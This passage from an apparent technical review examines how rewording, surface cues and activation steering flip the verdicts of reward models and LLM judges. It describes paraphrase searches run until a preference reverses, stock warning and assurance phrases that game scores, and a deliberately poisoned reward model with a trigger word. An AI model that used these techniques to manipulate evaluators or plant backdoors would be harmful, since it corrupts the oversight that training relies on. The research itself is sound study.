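Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, came closer to measuring verdicts. They asked Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B multiple-choice questions and computed the margin between the logit of the correct letter and the highest logit among the other letters. The same calculation applies to a judge choosing between labelled answers, although these models were answering questions rather than judging answers. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the 500 original questions correctly. Given six rewritten versions of each of those 399 questions, it answered 193 of the 2,394 versions incorrectly.

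Hu and colleagues first tried the gradient method from the previous section. They took the difference between the original and rewritten activations of the last token, halfway through the network, and used the gradient to estimate how much it would lower the margin. The estimated drop was almost never large enough to bring the margin to zero. The estimate also ranked the failures poorly, scoring 0.683 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original margin alone, with no information about the rewriting, scored 0.869. So the estimate m / ‖g‖ can be badly wrong in the middle of a large model, at least when it covers a single token.

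They then followed the difference through the later layers. If δ is the difference at one layer, the difference a few layers later is

(1 + q) δ + r

where r is at right angles to δ. Writing ρ for the length of r divided by the length of δ, we get

squared growth = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen's 64, the differences grew more for rewritings that caused an error than for harmless rewritings of the same question. On average, about 87 per cent of the extra squared growth was at right angles to the earlier difference. The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since r can have the same length whichever answer it points towards.

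Hu and colleagues tested the role of direction more directly by changing activations. For 72 rewritings that had caused errors, they moved the last token's activation at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question. This raised the margin by 2.15 on average and corrected 51 per cent of the answers. Random changes of the same length raised it by 0.01 and corrected 3 per cent. In a larger set of 187 errors, fully restoring the activation corrected 81 per cent. The other tokens' activations stayed the same, which may explain the remaining errors.

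The effective direction was different for each question, because the researchers calculated it from the original version of that question. It also depended on the order of the options. In a later experiment that used four orders, 28 of the 32 rewritings that caused an error did so in only one. Some of the errors may not be flips in the strict sense, because the rewriting may have changed the task. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, three of the six kinds of rewriting failed a conservative test of whether they preserved the task. But errors were about as common among the versions that passed, at 8.6 per cent against 7.4.

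### Non-robust features and superposition

Researchers first tried to explain this sensitivity in image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to see can alter the predicted class. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that such changes exploit *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the class but can be disturbed by a tiny change. On this view, the classifier has learned something true about its data, and it is fragile because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. In support of this, they found that networks trained on manipulated images, each labelled with the wrong class the manipulation targeted, still classified ordinary images correctly. A reward model could be fragile in the same way if certain phrases were common in the answers that people chose.

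This account is about patterns in the data and doesn't predict which internal directions will be sensitive. Two groups look for the cause in how networks store features: Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

Suppose a layer with d dimensions represents n features, each with its own direction vᵢ of length 1. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ, the activation is

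h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

A later layer that reads off feature 1 by measuring h along v₁ obtains

v₁ · h = x₁ + x₂(v₁ · v₂) + … + xₙ(v₁ · vₙ)

Everything after x₁ is *interference* from other features. If the directions are random, each overlap v₁ · vᵢ is typically about 1/√d, so its square averages 1/d. The gradient of the reading with respect to the n feature strengths has one entry of 1 and n − 1 entries equal to the overlaps. Its length is therefore about

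√(1 + (n − 1)/d)

With eight features per dimension, this comes to √9, or 3. Increasing feature 1 alone by 1 raises the reading by 1. The most efficient change to all the features together has the same effect with a total length of 1/3. It moves feature 1 by 1/9, and the other features supply the remaining eight ninths of the effect. With 4,096 dimensions, each of the other features moves by about 0.002.

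The factor of three is approximate because it assumes random directions and allows features to have negative strengths. If absent features can only increase, about half of the others can't help because they would have to decrease, and the factor drops to about √5, or 2.2. In a trained network, features that often occur together may also have directions that interfere less.

Superposition offers an explanation for sensitivity to inputs. One edit to an input can slightly alter many features, and changes to features unrelated to the one being read can together move h along the sensitive direction, v₁. Superposition does not make the reading more sensitive to direct edits of the activation, because the gradient of v₁ · h with respect to h is v₁, which has length 1 however many features there are. The distance to a flip at the last layer is therefore still m / ‖w‖.

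### How error correction helps

On ordinary text, interference stays small because few features are present at once and their contributions partly cancel. If 50 other features are present at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps typically add up to about √50 / 64, or 0.11. A network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a threshold, such as 0.3, and setting negative results to zero. A feature present at strength 1 still comes through at 0.7. But if the same 50 overlaps all had the same sign, they would add up to about 0.78 and pass the threshold. Gorton and Lewis point out that learned thresholds in general handle the interference that natural inputs produce, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that overwhelms them.

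The threshold also produces a plateau, where small changes have no effect on the next layer as long as the reading stays below 0.3. A change of length 0.4 along feature 1 would cross the threshold, while an even mixture of the same length would add only 0.28 to each of two features, and neither would cross it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this pattern, following a theoretical argument from 2024 that networks computing in superposition need such correction. Their exponents of 2.2 to 2.4 suggest a much gentler response than a sharp threshold would produce, unless the directions they tested were poor approximations of the real features.

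Correction and interference can both build up over many layers. A disturbance that stays below the thresholds may fade, while one that exceeds them reaches the next layer as if it were a real feature and can interfere again there. Whether a small change fades or grows depends partly on how it is spread across the features, which can't be determined from its length.

### Tests of the superposition account

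Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature occurred, because networks pack more features together when each one is rare. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, but vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in pairs of opposite directions.

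They also tested the reverse by training the networks on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the comparison they illustrate, the average overlap between features was half as large in the robust network. Networks trained this way were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

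Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ResNet18, a real image network. SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Activations might also become easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as varying along fewer directions. A strong, many-step attack raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Nobody has a method for changing superposition in a real network without changing anything else, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

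Stevinson and colleagues made the prediction more exact. Their small networks compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then had to decide which class had the most evidence. The researchers used the overlaps between the class directions to calculate which change to the input should be most effective. The attacks found by gradient search closely matched this calculation, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the others. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

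Attacks also carried over from one network to another more often when the networks' features were arranged similarly. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent of the attacks on one also worked on another. With uncorrelated data, which left the arrangement largely to chance, only 5 per cent did. Two reward models trained on similar comparisons might share weaknesses for the same reason, although these experiments don't test that.

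Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification in vision transformers, which apply the same type of network to images. An attack meant to make the model classify a truck as a car also raised or lowered the scores of unrelated classes such as horses and ships. With ten classes in two dimensions, these side effects correlated at 0.89 with the pattern predicted from the overlaps, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. The narrowest layer also cut accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent, so those models were poor classifiers. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, when the overlaps explained little of their structure, so the researchers claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

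Their analysis concerns classifiers whose class directions overlap. A reward model has only one output direction, w, so interference would have to come from overlaps between w and the features in the activation. If the irrelevant features span the whole activation space, at least one of them must affect a linear score, because no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Each feature's effect may be tiny. Whether the effects add up to reverse an evaluation depends on which features ordinary edits disturb, such as those that shift under paraphrasing in a reward model or follow the order of the answers in an LLM judge.

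## Can rewording an answer reverse a reward model's preference?

Rewording can reverse a reward model's preference, but estimates of how often it does vary widely. The estimates are much lower when researchers choose the edit in advance than when they keep rewriting until the preference flips. Most of these experiments compare scores before and after an edit and don't measure how much the model's activations changed.

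### Edits fixed in advance

To build the benchmark reWordBench, Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to the questions and answers in RewardBench. Some edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of each text. Others imitate ordinary variation, such as typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back. Each of the rest applies to a single subject, such as shortening the variable names in a program. Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and four LLM judges: GPT-4o and three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

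The quotation marks lowered no reward model's accuracy by more than 2.1 points, probably because the same edit shifts both scores by similar amounts and so barely changes the margin between them. Paraphrasing lowered the reward models' accuracy by between 8 and 16 points, and GPT-4o's by 7. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered the reward models' accuracy by between 20 and 39 points, which left several of them not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

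A fall in accuracy understates the number of flips, because some wrong verdicts become right. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 91 to 75 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of its verdicts flipped, and possibly many more. Some edits raised accuracy. For example, appending empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the texts raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 70.6 to 83.5 per cent.

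In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, while the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut reward models' accuracy from over 95 to 73 per cent, so the models had apparently learned to favour boxed answers.

Some of these falls reflect errors in the rewording rather than in the reward model. In the benchmark's own examples, translation turned the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into a statement beginning "It names", and converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". The paraphrases look better, but a paraphrase may still fix the flaw that made one answer worse. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the question as well as the answers, so the fall of 8 to 16 points doesn't measure the effect of rewording answers alone.

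### Loss of confidence without a flip

An edit can weaken a preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this using the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins, which they call the reward model's confidence. For each pair of answers, they subtract the confidence after an edit from the confidence before it. They then compute

effect size = average loss of confidence / standard deviation of the losses

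To check whether a loss could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reverse the signs of the individual differences many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. They test each reward model on ten kinds of edit. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 per cent, so they also correct for the number of tests.

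One audit covered 26 reward models, including some language models used as judges, on the chat questions of a benchmark called RM-Bench. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translating the answers into another language lowered that of 22. Extra spaces around the punctuation in the prompt affected only three. Four models showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten edits.

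For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer version of the Skywork model above, rewording answers with synonyms had an effect size of 0.449. If the changes in confidence followed a bell curve, the model's confidence would fall on about two thirds of the pairs and rise on the other third. Making the answers longer and more detailed, however, tended to raise its confidence.

An effect size doesn't measure how much confidence fell, because it divides the average loss by the standard deviation. An average loss of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.3, and so does an average loss of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.01, though the second loss would rarely flip a verdict. It is also unclear whether the edits preserve meaning. Zang and colleagues say in one passage that the reworded answers keep their meaning, but in another that synonyms and translation alter the core meaning.

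They also used each of ten reward models to train two chatbots, one on ordinary prompts and one on edited prompts. The larger a reward model's losses in the audit, the worse the second chatbot did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. However, they chose five reward models with low losses and five with high losses, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

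### What kind of wording matters?

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tried to find out which properties of a text a reward model rewards. They used Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs of conversations with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 properties, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

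score = constant for the pair + sum of β × (1 if the text has the property, otherwise 0)

Each β estimates how many points a property adds when the others stay the same. A labeller sees these properties in the text, and they need not correspond to directions inside the network. For a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose actual scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. For an earlier version not yet trained on this dataset, the estimates were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training therefore moved the scores towards harmlessness, the intended value, but left some reward for style.

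Another model, Mistral 7B, then lightly rewrote a random 1 per cent of the pairs. The reward model agreed with the human preference in 71 per cent of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74 per cent across the whole dataset. Of the five properties the researchers tracked, only tone had a significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by a factor of 1.13. That would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 11 per cent, so tone explains little of what happens to any one pair.

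Small margins between scores probably explain more of the reversals. Revel and colleagues found that the two scores in a pair were often almost equal, and that GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and equally harmless in 73 per cent of pairs. When the scores are that close, a small shift is enough to reverse the preference. The human preference is also less certain to be right in these cases, so some of the reversals may do no harm.

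### Rewriting until the verdict flips

The edits in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* are different because the researchers stopped as soon as one succeeded. A reward model R shows *preference instability* on answers A and B if at least one edit, turning them into A′ and B′, preserves people's preference for A but reverses the model's:

R(A) > R(B) but R(A′) < R(B′)

A single edit that reverses the preference is enough to meet the definition, no matter how many other edits leave it unchanged. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show how likely a reversal is in ordinary use.

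The paper tests three kinds of edit. The first is paraphrasing, using the same search as the earlier example about drinking, in which GPT-4o rewrites the most influential words for up to fifteen rounds. The second appends a warning to the better answer and an assurance of quality to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. The third inserts a trigger word into the prompt of a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when that word appears.

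The researchers tested four reward models. Two are recent Skywork models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The third, Beaver-7B, was developed for safety. The fourth, Poisoned-Reward-7B, has the planted trigger because 10 per cent of its training examples were poisoned. The test pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

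On HH, the paraphrase search reversed 41.0 per cent of Skywork-Llama's originally correct verdicts (586 of about 1,431). The rate was 37.8 per cent for Skywork-Qwen, 53.2 per cent for Beaver and 30.7 per cent for the poisoned model. On TruthfulQA, it ranged from 27.7 to 64.1 per cent.

These rates are high partly because the search had so many attempts. If each round had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of flipping the verdict, fifteen rounds would flip about 41 per cent of the pairs. The real rounds build on each other and use the gradient, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the search can succeed often even when any single rewording is unlikely to flip the verdict. The paper doesn't report how many rounds a typical flip took, or how well the same search would do if it rewrote randomly chosen words.

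The model's preferences on these pairs may also have been easy to reverse. Skywork-Llama agreed with the human preference in only 61.9 per cent of the original HH pairs and 28.4 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs, which is worse than guessing. A model that does this poorly may score the two answers almost equally even when it ranks them correctly. Flip rates broken down by the original score margin would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

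Fifteen rounds of rewriting could also change an answer's meaning. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and make only local edits, but they report no human ratings of the results. Their definition requires people to prefer the same answer before and after the rewriting, so the 41 per cent may include some pairs that don't meet it.

### Does a warning leave the meaning unchanged?

This problem is more serious for the appended phrases. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The better answer gives 2 August 1776, followed by a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading. The worse answer gives 4 July, followed by a statement that the response is helpful and safe. Adding these statements switched the reward model's preference from the better answer to the worse one.

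The researchers count this edit as preserving meaning because the two dates are unchanged. But the warning is a false claim that the correct answer is misleading, so adding it makes that answer worse. Someone who didn't know the date would have a reason to trust the other answer. Someone who did know it would probably still choose the correct one, which is all the definition requires, but no one seems to have asked people to rate these pairs.

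A good reward model should lower the first answer's score somewhat, but not so much that an answer with the wrong date scores higher. The flip rates (36.0 per cent for Skywork-Llama on HH, 76.0 for Beaver) therefore reflect both an unjustified reliance on stock phrases and a partly justified response to their content. Beaver flipped on 99.4 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs it had originally ranked correctly, so its safety training evidently did not stop mere claims about safety from changing its preference.

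Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test on computer programs. They added the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs, which doesn't change what the programs do or which one looks worse. They also tried an unfair version, adding "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse one.

The trigger word leaves the answers unchanged, so it raises no such question about meaning. It flipped 92.5 per cent of the poisoned model's correct verdicts on HH. This confirms that the poisoning worked, but it is little evidence of how sensitive reward models are when nobody has tampered with them.

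### Has the detector learned to recognise flips or rewritten text?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* blames the flips on features that are useful in training but brittle, in line with the idea of non-robust features. To find them, the researchers average each feature's activation over the tokens of an answer. With fⱼ for the average of feature j, the difference between two answers is

dⱼ = |fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B)|

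A feature is unstable if an edit shifts this difference strongly on average.

The definition doesn't involve the score, so a feature can be unstable without affecting the verdict. Because the definition averages over pairs, it can also miss features that matter. If an edit raises dⱼ by 0.5 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, the average change is zero and the feature counts as stable.

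The researchers then trained a small network on these differences at layer 12 to tell original pairs from edited pairs whose verdict had flipped. For paraphrases with Skywork-Llama on HH, its accuracy was 50.9 per cent with raw activations and 94.6 per cent with SAE features. Results for the other three reward models on HH were similar, at 51 to 56 per cent with raw activations and 92 to 95 per cent with SAE features.

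An SAE can't add information, because it computes its features from the same activations. It may do better here because averaging across tokens loses more information from the raw activations. Suppose a direction has a value of +1 on one token and −1 on another. The raw values average to 0, the same as if both had been 0. An SAE feature along that direction sets the negative value to zero before averaging, so its average is 0.5. The low figure for raw activations therefore shows only that their averages are a poor guide. Applying a random dictionary of the same size before averaging would show how much of the gain depends on what the SAE has learned.

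The random data split may also have put the baseline at a disadvantage. In one comparison, a classifier that used a compressed form of the raw activations detected the trigger word with 34.5 per cent accuracy, far below chance. This could happen if the split put an original pair in the training data and its edited version in the test data. The two look almost the same, so a classifier that has memorised the original gives the edited version the wrong label.

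The main doubt is that a detector could succeed by recognising GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o had rewritten every flipped pair in the experiment and none of the original pairs. The obvious control is a set of rewritten pairs whose verdict did not flip. The search failed on roughly 845 of Skywork-Llama's HH pairs, which would have provided plenty of these, but the procedure discarded the failed rewrites and the paper reports no such control.

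Some of the paper's other results suggest that the detector relies partly on style. When Anthropic's Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, the detector's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 72.5 per cent. Its ability to rank edited pairs above originals fell less, from 0.988 to 0.896 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a cut-off that no longer fitted. Even the remaining ability could come from writing habits that GPT-4o and Claude share. Detection also worked slightly better at earlier layers, which may stay closer to the wording. The researchers also found many SAE features that were rarely active on the original answers but strongly active on the edited ones. Any unfamiliar style would be expected to have this effect in an SAE trained only on HH text.

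### Two corrections and what they cost

If the unstable features cause the flips, suppressing them should restore the original preference. The paper's first correction, *feature steering*, selects the 200 SAE features whose activation rises most in edited answers. It replaces the layer 12 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out almost all of those features' contribution. The network then computes the score as usual.

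The second correction leaves the network alone and adds a learned term to its score:

corrected score = R(x, y) + c(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c is a linear function of the answer's normalised SAE features. Training pushes c to restore the correct ranking in edited pairs and to stay near zero in the original pairs. The paper calls this *residual correction*.

On HH, the results for the two Skywork models were as follows, in per cent:

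| Reward model and edit | Correction | Flips corrected | Original verdicts kept | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | Steering | 29.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | Residual | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrases | Steering | 25.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrases | Residual | 81.3 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
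| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Steering | 44.0 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | Residual | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, phrases | Steering | 60.5 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, phrases | Residual | 95.2 | 93.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

For paraphrases on Skywork-Llama, the percentages correspond to a test set of 176 flipped pairs and as many originals. Steering corrected 52 flips but reversed 25 verdicts that had been right. Residual correction fixed 36 and reversed 11. On these figures, steering does more good than harm only if flipped paraphrases make up at least a third of the pairs, and residual correction only if they make up about a quarter. (This counts only pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly.)

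Even the 52 corrected flips are weak evidence that the method found the cause. The search stops as soon as the margin drops to zero or below, so many flipped pairs probably lie just past the boundary, where almost any change could reverse them again. A control on the poisoned model supports this: suppressing 200 randomly chosen SAE features corrected 34.8 per cent of the paraphrase flips, compared with 35.4 per cent for the selected features. The selected features did better than random ones on the appended phrases (50.4 per cent against 27.0) and especially on the trigger word (95.1 against 14.1).

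Residual correction did much better on appended phrases, but its added term may have learned to reward warnings. In its training pairs, the warning always follows the better answer and the assurance always follows the worse one, so rewarding warnings would be enough to restore the right order. With new phrases it still corrected 68.7 per cent of Skywork-Llama's flips, but the warnings again followed the better answer. A test with the phrases swapped would show whether it had learned to ignore them or to reverse their effect.

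Steering lowered Skywork-Qwen's score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 83.0 to about 60, the largest drop among the models. The drop was almost the same whichever edit or dataset the researchers used to select the features, which suggests that the selected features were not the main cause. Replacing the activation with an SAE reconstruction may have caused most of it. The researchers trained the SAEs only on HH, and with the paraphrase settings the safety score stayed at about 93 per cent while the mathematics score fell from 73.2 to 37.2. Running the model on the reconstruction without suppressing any features would test this explanation.

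### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues changed the reward model's training instead. Their reward model learns to reproduce a numerical mark s for each answer y, and they added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase y′ differently:

loss = (R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The constant α, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and the edited reWordBench pairs.

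| Type of question | Standard, original | Standard, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtler comparisons, the penalty cut the fall in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from higher accuracy on the edited pairs. On safety questions, accuracy dropped on both original and edited pairs, and the fall shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs dropped more, by 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drops occurred because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

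The penalty also helped with edits that the reward model had not been trained on. One of these puts the better answer before the question and tells the model to ignore it. With α at 20, the penalty raised accuracy under this edit from 28.2 to 72.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 85.5 to 80.2 per cent. On paraphrases themselves, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from 5.0 to 1.4 points for Chat, but the fall barely changed for Chat Hard and grew slightly for Reasoning.

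Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. LLM judges preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, to allow for the judges' known bias towards longer answers, the penalised model's win rate ranged from 47 to 58 per cent across the tests.

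## What inside an LLM judge moves its verdict?

Few of the rewording experiments looked inside the reward model, but three groups of researchers have done so with LLM judges. They recorded the activations behind a shifted or mistaken verdict, then edited activations to see whether the verdict changed.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that such experiments can support. Suppose a note under an answer states that few earlier reviewers liked it, and the judge gives the answer a low mark. The note is *decodable* if a probe can detect its presence from the activations. An activation has *causal influence* if editing it changes the mark. The judge *used* the information if the note's effect on that activation produced the original low mark. Neither of the first two claims proves the third, because a probe may succeed with a direction that no later layer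 uses, and an added vector may lower the mark through computations that the judge never performs on real text.

### Seven surface cues

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges mark answers from 1 to 10, then added cues that leave the content of the answer alone. In one question, a man lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees, and the correct answer is that he is in a forest. The researchers wrote a flattering and an unflattering version of that answer for each cue:

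| Cue | Flattering version | Unflattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | "GPT-2:" before the answer |
| Length | A few extra explanatory phrases | Shorter sentences |
| Reviewers | Note that 96 per cent of reviewers rated it highly | Note that 19 per cent did |
| Citations | A plausible academic reference | "Citation needed" after the claims |
| Tone | Neutral, scholarly words | Irritable, emotional words |
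| Revision | Note that the answer was carefully revised | Note that no human reviewed it |
| Author | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate wrote it | Note that a known extremist wrote it |

They did this for 4,500 answers from nine benchmarks and tested seven judges. The unflattering versions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.85 points on average, while the flattering ones raised them by 0.24. The other judges also reacted more strongly to the unflattering versions. Qwen3-14B's scores fell the most (0.94 points) and GPT-4.1's the least (0.36), and flattery raised GPT-4.1's scores by only 0.02. The unedited answers averaged between 5 and 6 because the prompt reserved marks of 7 and above for truly exceptional answers, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the difference.

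The figure of 0.24 averages only five of the seven flattering cues. The other two lowered Llama's average mark, praise from reviewers by 0.46 points and the note about an advocate by 0.19. The average over all seven is 0.07. Only the claim of careful revision clearly raised the mark, by 0.77 points. The effects of the unflattering cues also varied widely, from 1.56 points for the reviewers' disapproval to 0.07 for an irritable tone.

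Some of these reactions may be reasonable. A judge that can't check a medical claim has a reason to mark it down if it comes with a note that no source supports it. Xu and colleagues answer this objection with a human study, in which graduate students compared edited and original answers and rated them almost exactly equal. But the students saw both versions and could tell that the answer itself hadn't changed, whereas the judge marked one version at a time. The published prompts also have a place for the answer but not the question, although the researchers' description of the method includes both. Without the question, the judge would have had little to assess besides the answer's surface features.

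The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to justify because the judge could have checked the working itself. The note about an extremist lowered the score by 0.55 points, and the reviewers' disapproval lowered it by 1.21.

### Estimating a direction for each cue

To find out what a cue does inside the judge, the researchers recorded the activation of the last token before the mark, at every layer, with and without the cue. The difference is

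Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue)

The researchers kept only the pairs in which the mark moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction, and estimated a direction in six ways. Three methods use the mean, the geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or the first principal component of the differences. The other three fit a flat boundary between ordinary activations and the most displaced ones, and take the direction perpendicular to it. The researchers scaled every direction to length 1.

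Methods of the same type agreed closely, with cosines of at least 0.91. Cosines between the two types were 0.55 to 0.65, or angles of about 50 to 57 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the estimated direction of a bias clearly depends on the method. It also depends on the selection of pairs. Every pair had a large change in its mark, so the estimated direction may include whatever accompanies a low mark in general, as well as the effect of the cue.

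A single direction doesn't describe all of the differences in activation. At layer 25 of 32 in Llama, the first principal component accounts for 39 to 47 per cent of their variance, depending on the cue, the first three for 71 to 79 per cent, and the first five for 84 to 89 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that each cue moves the activation within a space of three to five dimensions. One likely reason is that most cues add nearly the same words to every answer. These percentages don't measure how much each direction affects the mark. A direction with little variance could still have a large effect, as the vector w does in a reward model.

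### Reproducing the bias and removing it

The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on answers without any cue, adding α times the direction v at one layer. v has length 1, so α is the length of the change. They raised α as far as they could while at least 93 per cent of the outputs were still valid marks and the marks kept the original ranking of the answers at least as well as when the cue was in the text. They measured the shift in marks as the average number of points by which marks must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. If every mark falls by one point, the shift is 1.

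The table gives these shifts for four unflattering cues, with the best-performing direction for each.

| Cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 75.75 |
| Author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 58.20 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62.36 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 35.53 |

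Steering moved the marks about twice as far as the real cue did. After the researchers searched for stronger wordings of each cue, steering's effect was still 45 to 60 per cent larger.

Random directions of the same length had little effect. Xu and colleagues describe the cue directions' effect as an order of magnitude larger, though the ratio ranges from 5.9 to 11.1 across the six cues they steered. This control is easy to pass, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction that affects the mark.

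Swapping the directions between cues is a stricter test. If each direction only lowered marks, the one for missing citations should work just as well in place of the one for disapproving reviewers. The swapped directions had about 40 to 45 per cent of the effect of the originals, and 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of random directions. So the cues seem to share a component that lowers marks, and each adds something of its own. The test probably exaggerates how much each cue adds, since the researchers tuned α for the original direction and didn't retune it for the replacement.

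For answers whose mark had fallen by at least 2 points because of a cue, subtracting the vector closed 52 to 62 per cent of the gap between the biased and original marks. On examples not used to estimate the vector, it closed 45 to 54 per cent. Asking a language model to neutralise the wording closed only 9 to 15 per cent. Steering therefore removes about half of a strong bias but doesn't return each answer to its original mark.

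### Were these changes small?

Across all directions and cues, the strength α ranged from 2.19 at layer 7 to 75.75 at layer 31. Xu and colleagues plot the average norm of the activations at each layer, but they don't express α as a share of it. They report that activations with and without a cue differ in norm by less than 2 per cent before the last layer. A cue therefore mostly changes the activation's direction rather than its length, but we can't work out the angle from the norms alone.

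The largest change, with α at 75.75, made about 5 per cent of the outputs invalid as marks and lowered the rank correlation with the original marks to 0.58. The effects were this large because the method looks for the strongest change that the judge tolerates. The smallest change that alters a mark would be a better measure of how easily judgements shift.

Some of the weaker settings give a better idea of how small a change can be and still shift the marks. At layer 15, a change of length 5.70 along a boundary-based direction for the reviewers' disapproval shifted the marks by 1.74 points, slightly more than the real note did, and every output was a valid mark. At layer 7, a change of length 5.00 along the median direction shifted them by 1.33 points. So a change about thirteen times shorter than the strongest one was enough to imitate the real note's effect. As a share of the activation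 norm, the two changes probably differ by less, because norms usually grow with depth. Shorter changes almost always had smaller effects, but the published results don't show whether very short changes leave the mark as it was, as activation plateaus would suggest.

### Predicting which answers lose marks

The same directions can help predict when a cue will lower an answer's mark. Xu and colleagues projected each layer's activation onto two of the boundary-based directions and trained a logistic regression on the results to predict whether the mark would be at least 1 point lower than the unedited answer's. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen case with such a drop above a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance.

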